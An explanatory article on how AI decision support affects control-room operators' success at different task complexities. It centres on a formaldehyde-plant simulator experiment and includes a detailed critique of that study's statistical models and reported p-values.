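# AI decision support for operators and its effect on success in complex tasks

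## What do operators do, and how are complexity and success measured?

Operators monitor and control technical processes in chemical plants, power grids, reactors and air traffic, and intervene when something goes wrong. AI decision support ("the aid") is software that diagnoses the situation or recommends an action, but the operator still decides and acts. Older aids apply rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones use models trained on plant data, and some use language models.

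It is unclear when AI advice raises an operator's chance of success, and whether it still does so when the task is hard. In a formaldehyde control-room experiment by Amazu and colleagues, AI support did best at medium complexity, while simpler support appeared to do best at high complexity. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing what the operators were doing and what "complexity" and "success" meant in the study.

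### An abnormal event, step by step

Operators spend most of a shift watching, but an event such as a small leak in a nuclear reactor's cooling circuit requires them to follow an emergency procedure. *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction in Nuclear Power Plant* (Pang and Dai, 2025) reproduces part of a procedure for such a leak.

The operator first faces alarms, because pressure and water level fall, safety systems start automatically, and many of these changes set off their own alarms. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. The operator has to pick out the ones that matter, then work out whether the circuit is losing water, and from where, or whether an instrument has failed. This diagnosis determines which procedure to use. The procedure that Pang and Dai reproduce is event-based, meaning that it was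 written for one particular accident, so an operator who diagnoses the wrong accident will follow the wrong procedure. Plants also use symptom-based procedures, which start from the readings and contain more decision points.

The operator then acts, which requires checks and decisions along the way. Late in the recovery, the operator wants to stop the emergency pumps and return to the ordinary water supply. Step 23 is to check that the water leaving the core is far enough below its boiling point, and that the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, holds more than 2.0 metres of water. If the level is too low, the pumps stay on and the operator goes back to step 21. If both readings are good, the operator stops one set of pumps and repeats the check. Step 25 begins only after all the emergency pumps are off. The operator switches one valve to manual, confirms that someone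 has reset the emergency signal, opens the valve for the ordinary supply, checks three more valves, and adjusts the flow to hold the water level steady. This last action also tests the earlier work, because a level that doesn't respond is a sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the work in nearly the same way. Its December 2025 handbook for risk analysts lists five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. An operator can fail at any of them, and help with one may do nothing for another. For example, a better alarm display does little for an operator who noticed the right alarm but misunderstood it.

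### Where an aid fits in

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed four functions that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function partly or wholly. For example, a plant may collect every reading automatically but leave every valve to a person. The more of this work the machine does, the higher the degree of automation. Decision support mainly covers analysing information and choosing an action.

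Within that middle ground, products that share a screen can do different jobs. Alarm prioritisation ranks alarms by importance to make the critical ones stand out. This is a light form of analysis, and the operator still has to find both the cause and the remedy. An on-screen procedure is the paper procedure moved to a display, sometimes with live readings next to each step. It helps the operator carry out a response once somebody has decided which procedure applies. An AI recommendation covers more of the work, because the model uses the readings to name a probable cause and propose what to do. However, operators have already trained on a procedure's fixed steps, whereas they have to judge each new diagnosis from a model on the spot. How often they should accept it depends on the aid's reliability, which is the share of cases in which its advice is correct.

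The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the hard part, which is handling rare and badly understood events. The people who must handle those events have lost practice, since skills fade without use, and have also lost their feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that feel. An operator who has to take over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Researchers now usually call this feel situation awareness, meaning an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. They often measure it by freezing a simulation and asking the operator questions about it.

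Bainbridge was writing mostly about plants that run themselves until they fail. An operator with an aid still makes the decisions, so the argument applies only partly, and best to an operator who has got used to accepting whatever the aid recommends. Bainbridge also doubted the value of advice, because people who follow it react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aiding made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. One old study, which Bainbridge covers in a sentence, is weak evidence about modern aids, but the mechanism is plausible and does not depend on 1980s computers.

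### Complexity, difficulty, workload and time pressure

Task complexity is how many elements, links, changes and uncertainties a task contains, while difficulty is how often people fail at it. People confuse the two in everyday speech and in some experiments. This is a problem here because if "complex" meant "often failed", the claim that operators do worse on complex tasks would be true by definition.

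Complexity is one cause of difficulty. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* recounts that reasoning tasks consistently get harder as people have to handle more relations at once. But very simple tasks can also be difficult. Bainbridge notes that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a single gauge where almost nothing happens.

The complexity of a task depends on the operator's instructions as well as the equipment. *Beyond Psychometrics* illustrates this with simulated systems that people either explore freely or have to hold at a target, where the complexity differs even though the system is the same. By the same logic, "shut the plant down safely" and "keep it producing while you fix the fault" are different tasks on the same plant.

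Workload is the mental effort that a task demands, and it depends on the person as well as the task. Pang and Dai give the example of opening spray valves to cool a reactor. An experienced operator just opens them, while a novice first has to work out which system they belong to. The standard questionnaire for measuring workload is NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time demand, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers also use bodily signs such as pupil size.

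Time pressure is the time a task needs relative to the time available. It tends to rise with complexity, because tasks with more parts take longer. Experimenters can limit it in a laboratory. Participants in *Better together?* (2026) assigned students to rooms, either six students to four rooms under two constraints or eight students to six rooms under eight constraints. They received six of the simple problems but only three of the complex ones, to keep total time on task comparable. Researchers studying real incidents don't have this control. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* graded actual satellite failures by whether both modules of an instrument had failed at once and whether the Beijing ground station could observe the satellite directly. A failure with neither complication was level 1, a failure with one was level 2, and a failure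 with both was level 3. This is a good method because the grade depends on the equipment, not on how well the team performed. But a satellite out of view also requires more steps, so higher-grade failures probably take longer to handle.

### One way to calculate complexity

Grades of 1 to 3 are coarse. Pang and Dai used two older ideas to give every step of a procedure a number.

Halstead's E, from 1977, estimates the effort of writing a computer program. Pang and Dai apply it to clicks and key presses. Count the kinds of action in a step (a), the kinds of object acted on (b), the total number of actions (A) and the total number of times an object comes into use (B). Then

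E = a × B × (A + B) × log₂(a + b) / (2b)

Step 25 of the leak procedure has 45 actions of 5 kinds and 44 uses of 10 kinds of object. Its score is 5 × 44 × 89 × log₂15 / 20, or about 3,825. Setting one valve and starting one pump scores about 145.

Entropy is the other ingredient. Draw the step as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and sort the boxes into classes of boxes that look alike. If p is the share of boxes in each class, the entropy is

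H = −Σ p log₂ p

A regular diagram has few classes and low entropy. Take two diagrams with seven boxes each. In one, four boxes have a single arrow in and a single arrow out, and the other three are all different, which gives 1.66. In the other only three boxes match and the result is 2.13. Pang and Dai compute three entropies per step, for its logic, its size and the information it requires. For size they count two boxes as alike only if they have the same neighbours. In step 25 no two of the eleven boxes do, so the entropy is log₂11, or 3.46. (The figure for the logic of step 25, 2.05, looks slightly off, because the shares in the printed sum add up to ten elevenths.)

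They then put the four numbers on a common scale, multiply each by a weight, and take the square root of the sum of squares. The weights are all between 23% and 26%, so the four numbers count about equally. Step 25 scores 1.83, the second highest of the thirty steps they analysed, whose scores range from 0.30 to 2.17.

Six graduate students with two to three years of weekly simulator practice worked through the thirty steps. The complexity score accounted for 78.5% of the variation between steps in average operation time and 67.9% of the variation in NASA-TLX ratings. Each extra point on the score was associated with about 74 more seconds of operation time.

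That is a strong fit, partly because E counts actions, and actions take time. Pang and Dai also left diagnosis and planning out of the count of interface actions, because these happen in the operator's head and don't show on the screen. This omission matters for judging AI advice, because the advice is supposed to help with diagnosis. An earlier measure called TACOM partly fills the gap. According to *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* (2025), it covers the amount of information, the number of operations, the complexity of the logic, and how much domain knowledge and engineering judgement a task requires. Pang and Dai compared their score only with time and workload, and left for future work the question of whether it predicts errors.

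### Success probability

Success probability is the chance that an operator brings the situation to a defined safe outcome in the time available. In a simulator, researchers estimate it as the share of operators who succeed. If 16 of 20 succeed, the estimate is 80%, but with so few people the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. This much uncertainty is very common in small experiments on operators.

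Serious accidents at real plants are too rare to count, so engineers use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of error from the conditions of the task. In SPAR-H, a common method described in the NRC handbook, the analyst splits the operator's job into diagnosis and action and gives each a base probability of error. The analyst then considers eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and the human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst assigns a multiplier to each factor that clearly affects performance and multiplies the base probability by all of them.

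A draft NRC worksheet from 1999 shows typical values. A highly complex diagnosis has a multiplier of 5 and an obvious one 0.1. With a base of 0.01, the error probability is 0.05 for the complex diagnosis and 0.001 for the obvious one, a fiftyfold difference from complexity alone. Now add high stress (2) and barely adequate time (10). The multipliers come to 100, and 0.01 × 100 would make error a certainty. When results get that high, analysts switch to a corrected formula, in which M is the product of the multipliers:

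error probability = base × M / (base × (M − 1) + 1)

Here it gives about 0.50.

These numbers are less precise than they look. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* notes that the method's source documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and sets out to explain it. For AI, a bigger limitation is that SPAR-H cannot predict when an aid will help at medium complexity but not at high complexity. An aid is not among the eight factors, so an analyst would presumably enter it under the human-machine interface. Because the factors' multipliers are multiplied together, an aid that halves the error probability on a simple task would then roughly halve it on a complex one too. To represent an aid whose effect varies with complexity, the analyst would already have to know that effect from experiments and set the multiplier by hand.

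### Why speed, workload and success can come apart

Operators who work faster and report less workload aren't necessarily more successful, and a faster step doesn't always have a lower workload. In Pang and Dai's results, step 6 took the students 45 seconds on average, and they rated its workload at 43. Step 12 took 16 seconds, but they rated its workload at 60.

Success is a separate matter again. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method that the NRC documented in 2022, makes the reason easy to see. Analysts using it estimate two probabilities: that the operator gets something wrong (Pc), and that time runs out (Pt). The chance of success is then

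success probability = (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

In an invented example, operators without an aid have a Pc of 0.10 and a Pt of 0.20, so they succeed 72% of the time. An aid speeds them up, which lowers Pt to 0.05, but they sometimes accept its wrong diagnoses, which raises Pc to 0.30. They are now faster and may well feel less loaded, but they succeed only about 67% of the time. An aid could equally slow operators down and make them safer, if there is time to spare. However, operators can still make mistakes when they have plenty of time. The NRC handbook gives the example of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, where they had many hours.

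### Augmentation and synergy

A claim that an aid "helps" also needs a comparison. Augmentation means people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

Suppose operators alone handle 70% of events successfully, the AI alone would handle 85%, and operators with the AI handle 80%. The gain of ten percentage points over operators alone is augmentation. Synergy would require the pair to beat the AI's 85%. The pair falls short of that because operators lose more by rejecting or mishandling good advice than they gain by catching bad advice. Experiments that never test the AI alone on the same events can detect augmentation but not synergy.

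## What happened when AI support was tested at three levels of complexity?

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) examined how 92 people coped when a simulated formaldehyde plant went wrong three times. It compared four kinds of support, ranging from a plain alarm list and a paper booklet to an AI that recommended what to do.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two-hour sessions, with an hour of training and then an hour on the three scenarios. The participants had a mean age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering who knew the chemistry but had no real experience as operators, and a few were university staff. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 participants (22, 23, 21 and 21 per group). Everyone faced all three scenarios,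 but each group had only one kind of support.

### The plant and its three faults

The simulated plant turns methanol into formaldehyde. A pump draws liquid methanol from a storage tank, a heater turns it into gas, and the gas mixes with compressed air and goes through a hot reactor. Heat exchangers cool the product, and water then absorbs it. The plant has 80 alarms, including some nuisance alarms unrelated to the actual problem. Participants watched three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed diagram of one section, and a support panel with the alarm list.

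The low-complexity scenario involves the methanol tank. Nitrogen has to flow in as methanol is pumped out, or the pressure falls, air gets in and the tank can eventually implode. The automatic nitrogen controller fails, so the participant has to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow.

At medium complexity the nitrogen supply itself fails, so adjusting the valve doesn't help. The participant has to work this out and switch to a backup supply, which takes two minutes to start. Meanwhile the pressure keeps dropping, so the participant should reduce the pump's power to slow the drop.

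In the high-complexity scenario, set in another part of the plant, a temperature controller fails between the heat exchangers and the absorber, and the manual control for the cooling water fails too. The participant is supposed to try the manual control, see that it doesn't work, and call a supervisor, who explains that only a field operator can repair the fault on site. While waiting for the repair, the participant has to adjust the reactor's cooling during an alarm flood to keep it from overheating. The scenario ends after 18 minutes, when the researchers assume the field operator has finished the repair.

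In the two tank scenarios, participants succeeded if the pressure was normal or rising at the end and the plant had not shut down. In the reactor scenario, they succeeded if the reactor's highest temperature alarm never went off. Amazu and colleagues also scored the consequences from 1 (safe) to 5 (an imploded tank or an overheated reactor), with air in the tank and a plant shutdown in between. A participant who let some air into the tank but then restored the pressure therefore still succeeded, but with a worse consequence score.

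Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Experiment data* that they varied complexity through the number of alarms and steps. These are reasonable measures of complexity, but each level has only one scenario, and the hardest, the reactor scenario, also has a different goal. There, participants cope with a problem until somebody else fixes it, whereas in the tank scenarios they fix the problem themselves.

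### Four kinds of support

Each group had everything that the previous group had, with one change.

Group 1 had an alarm list that showed every alarm in white, whatever its importance, and a paper booklet with a procedure for each of the 80 alarms. Group 2 had the same booklet, plus alarm prioritisation. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the prioritisation as a colour scheme, with yellow for low priority, orange for medium and red for high.

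Group 3 kept the coloured alarms but read the procedures on screen. Participants clicked on a section of the plant, then on an alarm, and the steps appeared. The paper and screen versions followed the same format of troubleshooting, acting, and then evaluating whether the action worked. Participants found pages in the paper booklet using a table of contents and yellow tags that marked the sections.

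Group 4 had all of this plus a box with AI recommendations. Participants could follow the AI, the on-screen procedures or both.

Comparing neighbouring groups isolates the effect of each addition, so the effect of the AI is the difference between Groups 3 and 4. Comparing Groups 2 and 4 mixes the effect of the AI with that of moving the procedures from paper to screen, and no group used the AI with paper procedures. The AI also never ran the plant alone, so the experiment can show whether operators did better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether operators and AI together did better than either alone (synergy).

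### How the AI worked

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aid was built around a dynamic influence diagram. An influence diagram maps a decision. Some boxes stand for uncertain facts, such as the pressure in the tank, some for choices, such as the nitrogen flow, and some for costs. Arrows show what affects what, and each uncertain fact has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. "Dynamic" means that the diagram repeats over time. This one has ten copies, one minute apart, and the pressure predicted in one copy feeds into the next, so the aid can forecast the next ten minutes.

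Most of the probabilities came from physics rather than records of past faults. For example, the ideal gas law gives the pressure in the tank from the amount of gas and the space it fills. The diagram works with ranges instead of exact values, so the researchers took 25 values from each range, put them into the equation, and calculated how often the result fell into each pressure range.

The aid first checks whether the readings make sense together. It calculates

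conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the readings. The top of the fraction is how likely the readings would be if they had nothing to do with each other, and the bottom is how likely they are together according to the model. A result above zero means that the combination is suspicious.

In an invented example, the nitrogen valve is on automatic 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. But the automatic setting normally keeps the flow up, so the model gives the combination a probability of only 0.1%. The conflict is log(0.045 / 0.001), or about 3.8. The aid then checks whether a possible fault removes the conflict. If a broken controller has a probability of 0.1%, and occurs together with an automatic setting and a low flow 0.09% of the time, the new figure is log(0.9 × 0.05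 × 0.001 / 0.0009), or about −3. This is below zero, so the aid identifies the controller as the cause.

Next, the aid compares possible actions by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here a is an action, h is a possible outcome, U is how good or bad that outcome is, and P(h | e) is its probability given the readings. Utilities are measured in money, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose an implosion costs the same and has a 30% probability if the operator leaves the valve on automatic, but a 1% probability if they set the flow by hand. The expected costs are then $300,000 and $10,000, so the aid recommends setting the flow by hand.

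The diagram's advice is imprecise because it gives ranges. In the low-complexity scenario, it recommends a nitrogen flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour. A second program narrows this to 5.6. It uses reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trying actions and receiving a higher reward the closer the plant stayed to its targets. This kind of program is hard to inspect, so the researchers added a safety check. If the program's number falls outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range.

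The operator then sees the probable cause, the likely consequences and a short list of steps. The list leaves out steps in the ordinary procedure that the situation doesn't require. According to *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the aid could give the cause of a failure before the first alarm. A button blinked whenever the advice changed, and participants pressed it to accept the advice. They still had to carry out every step themselves.

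The aid could also correct its diagnosis. In the medium-complexity scenario, it first diagnosed a fault in the automatic control because the readings looked the same as in the low-complexity scenario. When the conflict was still there ten seconds later, it changed its diagnosis to a fault in the nitrogen supply and recommended the backup.

However, the aid was weaker in the reactor scenario. Mietkiewicz and colleagues decided that modelling the whole process was not feasible, so they built a narrower model for that scenario only. It recommends switching the cooling water to manual, which doesn't work, and then advises the participant to call the supervisor. After that, it suggests what cooling temperature to use if the reactor gets too hot or too cold. The medium and high complexity tasks therefore differed in the model used as well as in complexity, and the harder task had the less complete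 model.

### How often each group succeeded

Amazu and colleagues estimated success probabilities with a Bayesian network, which is like an influence diagram without the choices and the values assigned to outcomes. They trained it on the simulator's records to predict failure from the scenario, the kind of support, and behaviour such as how many alarms a participant acknowledged. It was right in 89.5% of the cases they held back for testing, compared with about 72% for always predicting success.

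| Support | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: paper procedures, no alarm prioritisation | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Group 2: paper procedures, alarm prioritisation | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Group 3: on-screen procedures, alarm prioritisation | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Group 4: on-screen procedures, alarm prioritisation, AI | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

At low complexity nearly everyone succeeded, so no kind of support could have raised success much. At medium complexity the AI group had the highest success rate, five percentage points above the group with on-screen procedures alone. At high complexity the AI group's success rate was five points below that of the on-screen procedures group and 21 points below that of the group with paper procedures and coloured alarms.

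Most of the 21-point gap in success appears before the AI is added. Success falls from 0.52 to 0.36 when the procedures move from paper to screen, and from 0.36 to 0.31 when the AI is added. Amazu and colleagues tested error rates and found neither step statistically significant, and the groups rank differently at high complexity in a second model in the same paper.

The scenario mattered far more than the support. Amazu and colleagues measured how much knowing each fact about a run reduced the uncertainty about whether the participant would fail. The number of alarms scored 0.26, the scenario 0.20, and the kind of support 0.01. The measure pools all three scenarios, including one that nearly everybody passed, so the low score doesn't mean that support is useless. But even the best-supported group failed about half the time in the reactor scenario.

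### What prioritising alarms and moving procedures to a screen changed

Amazu and colleagues also compared neighbouring groups without the Bayesian network. They report p-values, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the support had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Alarm prioritisation made little difference in the tank scenarios, where there were few alarms to prioritise. In the reactor scenario it lowered the error rate (p = 0.034). This was the only significant result among nine comparisons of error rates between neighbouring groups. It fits the tool's purpose, because only the reactor scenario had an alarm flood.

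Group 2 had longer "response times" than Group 1 in the reactor scenario (p = 0.002). For this scenario, Amazu and colleagues define response time as the time of the last activity before the temperature spikes, and they also call it survival time. A longer time should therefore be better, although they discuss it as if it were a drawback. Group 1 was more accurate, however (p = 0.008), meaning that its participants set values closer to those in the procedure.

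Moving the procedures to a screen had mixed effects. At low complexity, participants responded faster (p = 0.029). At medium complexity, Group 3 had more good performances and fewer poor ones, while Group 2 had more of both (p = 0.045). In the reactor scenario, the only significant difference was that Group 3 acknowledged fewer alarms (p = 0.005).

In Amazu and colleagues' *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, participants with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated the support from their procedures slightly higher on average than the other groups did.

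### What the AI changed

The table below compares the AI group with the group that had on-screen procedures alone. "No clear difference" means the result was not significant.

| Measure | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (first switch to manual) | faster | faster | no clear difference |
| Response time (key corrective action) | no clear difference | faster | no clear difference |
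| Recovery time (until the pressure alarm clears) | faster | faster | not measured |
| Accuracy of the value set | no clear difference | better | no clear difference |
| Number of alarms | fewer | fewer | no clear difference |
| Alarms acknowledged | fewer | no clear difference | more |
| Consequences | no clear difference | better | no clear difference |
| Error rate | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

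In the tank scenarios, AI support improved reaction and recovery times so much that the p-values round to zero. The AI group also had fewer alarms, probably because participants who learn the cause early can act before the problem spreads. At low complexity, the group opened fewer procedures too, which suggests that many participants relied on the AI's shorter list.

The AI did not significantly lower the error rate at any level, including medium complexity, where it did best. At that level, it improved the consequences instead (p = 0.004). Under the scoring rules, a participant can let the tank drop briefly below 0.98 atmospheres, which lets in some air, then restore the pressure and still succeed. Faster participants are more likely to keep the pressure above that limit. Keeping air out of a methanol tank is a real safety benefit because the mixture is flammable, but it is a different benefit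 from preventing failures.

Abbas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged each participant's results over the three scenarios. People with the AI reacted and recovered faster and were more accurate, but recovery status and consequences were nearly the same with and without it.

In the reactor scenario, almost all the benefits disappeared. The only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018), and it is unclear whether that is good. Amazu and colleagues count it as better alarm management when they discuss alarm prioritisation, but elsewhere they treat acknowledging many alarms as a sign that someone has not spotted the critical one. They also credit the AI with faster recovery in all scenarios, although they didn't measure recovery time in this one because the repair was the field operator's job.

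Workload and situation awareness changed less than response speed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 48 participants with and without the AI. Those with it reported less frustration, but their overall NASA-TLX workload was not significantly different. Their answers to questions about the plant during the scenarios suggested lower situation awareness, but a questionnaire afterwards found no difference. The result from the live questions is hard to interpret because the AI group answered right after specific actions, while the other groups answered at set times, around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes.

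### What Amazu and colleagues concluded

Amazu and colleagues concluded that AI support was promising at low to moderate complexity and limited at high complexity. They were surprised that coloured alarms with a paper booklet had the highest success probability in the reactor scenario, and suggested that paper's simplicity and familiarity might be an advantage in very complex situations. They recommend matching support to the situation instead of assuming that more advanced technology always gives better outcomes.

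The recommendation is sensible even on a cautious reading of the data, because the aid clearly sped people up in two scenarios but had no clear benefit in the third. The explanation about paper is much more speculative. The experiment did not measure whether familiarity helped, and error rates did not differ significantly between paper and screen. The reactor scenario also had a less complete AI model and a fault that nobody could repair from the control room, and the researchers observed participants abandoning the AI when it seemed to conflict with the on-screen procedure.

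## How firm is the finding that AI support did not help at high complexity?

Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to data from the same experiment. At high complexity, the AI group ranks third out of four in the Bayesian network but first in the logistic regression.

| Support | Success at high complexity, Bayesian network | Success at high complexity, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
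| Group 1: paper procedures, no alarm prioritisation | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Group 2: paper procedures, alarm prioritisation | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Group 3: on-screen procedures, alarm prioritisation | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Group 4: on-screen procedures, alarm prioritisation, AI | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Amazu and colleagues note that the kind of support matters more in the regression than in the Bayesian network, but their conclusions about high complexity follow the network. Predictive accuracy doesn't settle which model to believe. The network predicted correctly 89.5% of the time and the regression 86%, and in both models the scenario and the number of alarms were the two strongest predictors. A model could therefore rank the four groups incorrectly and still predict nearly as well.

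### Why the two models disagree

Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability of failure, the model here looks roughly like this:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × scenario + b₃ × alarms + …

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of failure, and the b's are coefficients that the software fits to the data. In the version with every predictor, Amazu and colleagues report one coefficient for group (−2.16) and one for scenario (3.89). So they seem to have entered the groups as numbers from 1 to 4, which treats support as a numerical quantity.

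This is a strong assumption. If they rescaled the group numbers to run from 0 to 1, as they did with other data from the experiment, each step up in support changes the right-hand side by a third of −2.16, or −0.72, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 0.49. By this equation, among participants who behave alike, colouring the alarms, moving the procedures to a screen and adding the AI each roughly halve the odds of failure, equally on easy and hard scenarios. There is no reason to expect three such different changes to have the same effect.

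The model doesn't appear to have an interaction term, which would let the effect of the group depend on the scenario. Without one, it could show the AI helping at medium complexity and hurting at high complexity only if differences in behaviour between the groups outweighed the fixed group effect. The results are what one would expect from such a model. Success never falls from one group to the next in any scenario, rising from 0.94 to 0.97 at low complexity, from 0.79 to 0.89 at medium and from 0.31 to 0.45 at high. The AI's first place in the reactor scenario is therefore weak evidence that it helped there, since the model would tend to put it first anyway if it helped in the tank scenarios.

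The Bayesian network links the kind of support to complexity, so each group's pattern can differ between scenarios. This makes it the better model for this question, but it requires estimating twelve separate probabilities from twenty-odd people each, so the estimates are noisy.

Both models also adjust for behaviour that the support itself changes. For example, the AI group had fewer alarms in the tank scenarios, and a coefficient that compares participants with the same number of alarms leaves out this benefit. Response time is a bigger problem because in the reactor scenario it is the participant's survival time, which is close to being the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. The success probabilities in the table mix these effects with those of the support, so neither model isolates what the support did.

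The effect of group in the regression isn't very stable either. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire scores for workload and situation awareness, the stepwise procedure for selecting predictors dropped group. But participants filled in these questionnaires after each scenario, when they probably had a good idea of how it had gone.

### What the direct tests show

Amazu and colleagues also made a simpler comparison without the models, using chi-squared tests to compare how many people failed in neighbouring groups. In the reactor scenario, adding alarm prioritisation gave p = 0.034, moving from paper to on-screen procedures gave p = 0.555, and adding the AI gave p = 0.176. They did not directly test paper procedures with prioritised alarms (0.52) against the AI (0.31), which is the comparison that makes the result striking.

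Even the one significant result needs some caution, because it is one of nine tests of error rates. If no kind of support had any effect, nine independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time. The chance of such a false positive is lower here, perhaps 26%, because almost nobody failed at low complexity, so three of the tests had hardly any chance of reaching significance. Alarm prioritisation still has the best-supported effect on success in the experiment.

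A change in the AI's effect with complexity is harder to establish than a difference between two groups. In the Bayesian network, the five-point gain at medium complexity and the five-point loss at high complexity each amount to about one person in a group of 21. Amazu and colleagues didn't test whether the two effects differ.

### The p-values don't fit the success table

If 36% of one group and 31% of the other succeeded, with 21 people in each, the difference is about one person, for example eight successes against seven. A chi-squared test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.75, or 1 with Yates's correction, a common adjustment for small samples. The published p-value is 0.176, which no possible numbers of successes in two groups of 21 would give, with or without the correction.

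The p-values for medium complexity also don't match the success probabilities. Probabilities of 0.87 and 0.86 should give a p-value close to 1, but the reported value is 0.339. Probabilities of 0.69 and 0.87 should give about 0.25 or less, but the reported value is 0.806. The tests and the Bayesian network apparently used different counts, and Amazu and colleagues don't report the counts for either.

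It is possible to work backwards. With Yates's correction, the following numbers of successes reproduce all three p-values for the reactor scenario:

| Support | Reconstructed successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 of 23 | 22% |
| Group 2 | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Group 3 | 10 of 23 | 43% |
| Group 4 (AI) | 5 of 24 | 21% |

This is a guess, and the group sizes don't match the 22, 23, 21 and 21 people Amazu and colleagues say they analysed. If it is right, the AI group would have done no better than the group with white alarms and a paper booklet. The screen would account for 13 points of the fall in success from Group 2 to Group 4 and the AI for 23, instead of 16 and 5 in the Bayesian network.

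The missing comparison between Group 2 and the AI group would also be significant, at p = 0.027. That would be some evidence, though not strong, that the full AI package was worse than coloured alarms with a booklet. These are the best and worst of the four groups, and picking the most extreme of six possible pairs after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely. The crudest correction for this, multiplying the p-value by six, gives 0.16.

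However, an earlier analysis by Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no difference in overall performance in the reactor scenario between 21 people with on-screen procedures and 21 with the AI (p = 1.00). Amazu and colleagues' measure of overall performance depends partly on whether the reactor stayed safe. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same measure, a 23-point gap in success between these groups would be surprising.

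Existing data can settle this without a new experiment. Amazu and colleagues put the simulator logs online with *Experiment data*, and the logs include the alarms and the reactor's maximum temperature. Someone could count the runs in each group in which the highest temperature alarm went off, and publish the twelve pairs of numbers. Until then, it is not clear whether the AI group's disadvantage compared with the group using on-screen procedures alone amounted to about one person or about five.

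### How many people would a clear answer need?

Suppose the success probabilities in the Bayesian network are exactly right. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. For two groups with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and an average of p̄, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

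The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 86 people per group for 0.52 against 0.31, and about 1,400 for 0.36 against 0.31, the effect of the AI alone. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a gap a quarter of the size needs roughly sixteen times as many people.

With 21 to 23 people in each group, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.52 versus 0.31 was about 29%. For 0.36 versus 0.31, it was about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result if the AI had no effect.

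A non-significant result from a test this weak is very little evidence about whether the AI helps. If success really was 36% without the AI and 31% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect runs from about 34 percentage points worse to 24 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the AI does harm, or that it raises success by 20 points, which would be a very good result in a reactor emergency.

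### More participants would not fix everything

Even with 1,400 people per group, the study would only show how the AI affects success with this particular reactor fault. That fault is the only high-complexity scenario, and its different goal, its plant section or its less complete AI model could each explain why the AI did worse there. Researchers would need to test several hard scenarios to draw conclusions about high complexity in general.

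The scenarios also differed in their order. *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* (Amazu, Demichela and colleagues, 2023) describes the reactor scenario as the last of the three. By then participants were more practised, and possibly more tired. Those in the AI group had also just been through two faults in which the AI's advice worked, but in the reactor scenario its first recommendation did not.

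The 2023 study also weakens the explanation that participants did well with the booklet because paper was familiar. Amazu and colleagues reported that both the paper and on-screen formats were new to the participants, who were all trained to use them, and argued that this removed any effect of familiarity. The explanation remains possible because people are generally used to reading from paper, but no group had an advantage from having used its booklet before.

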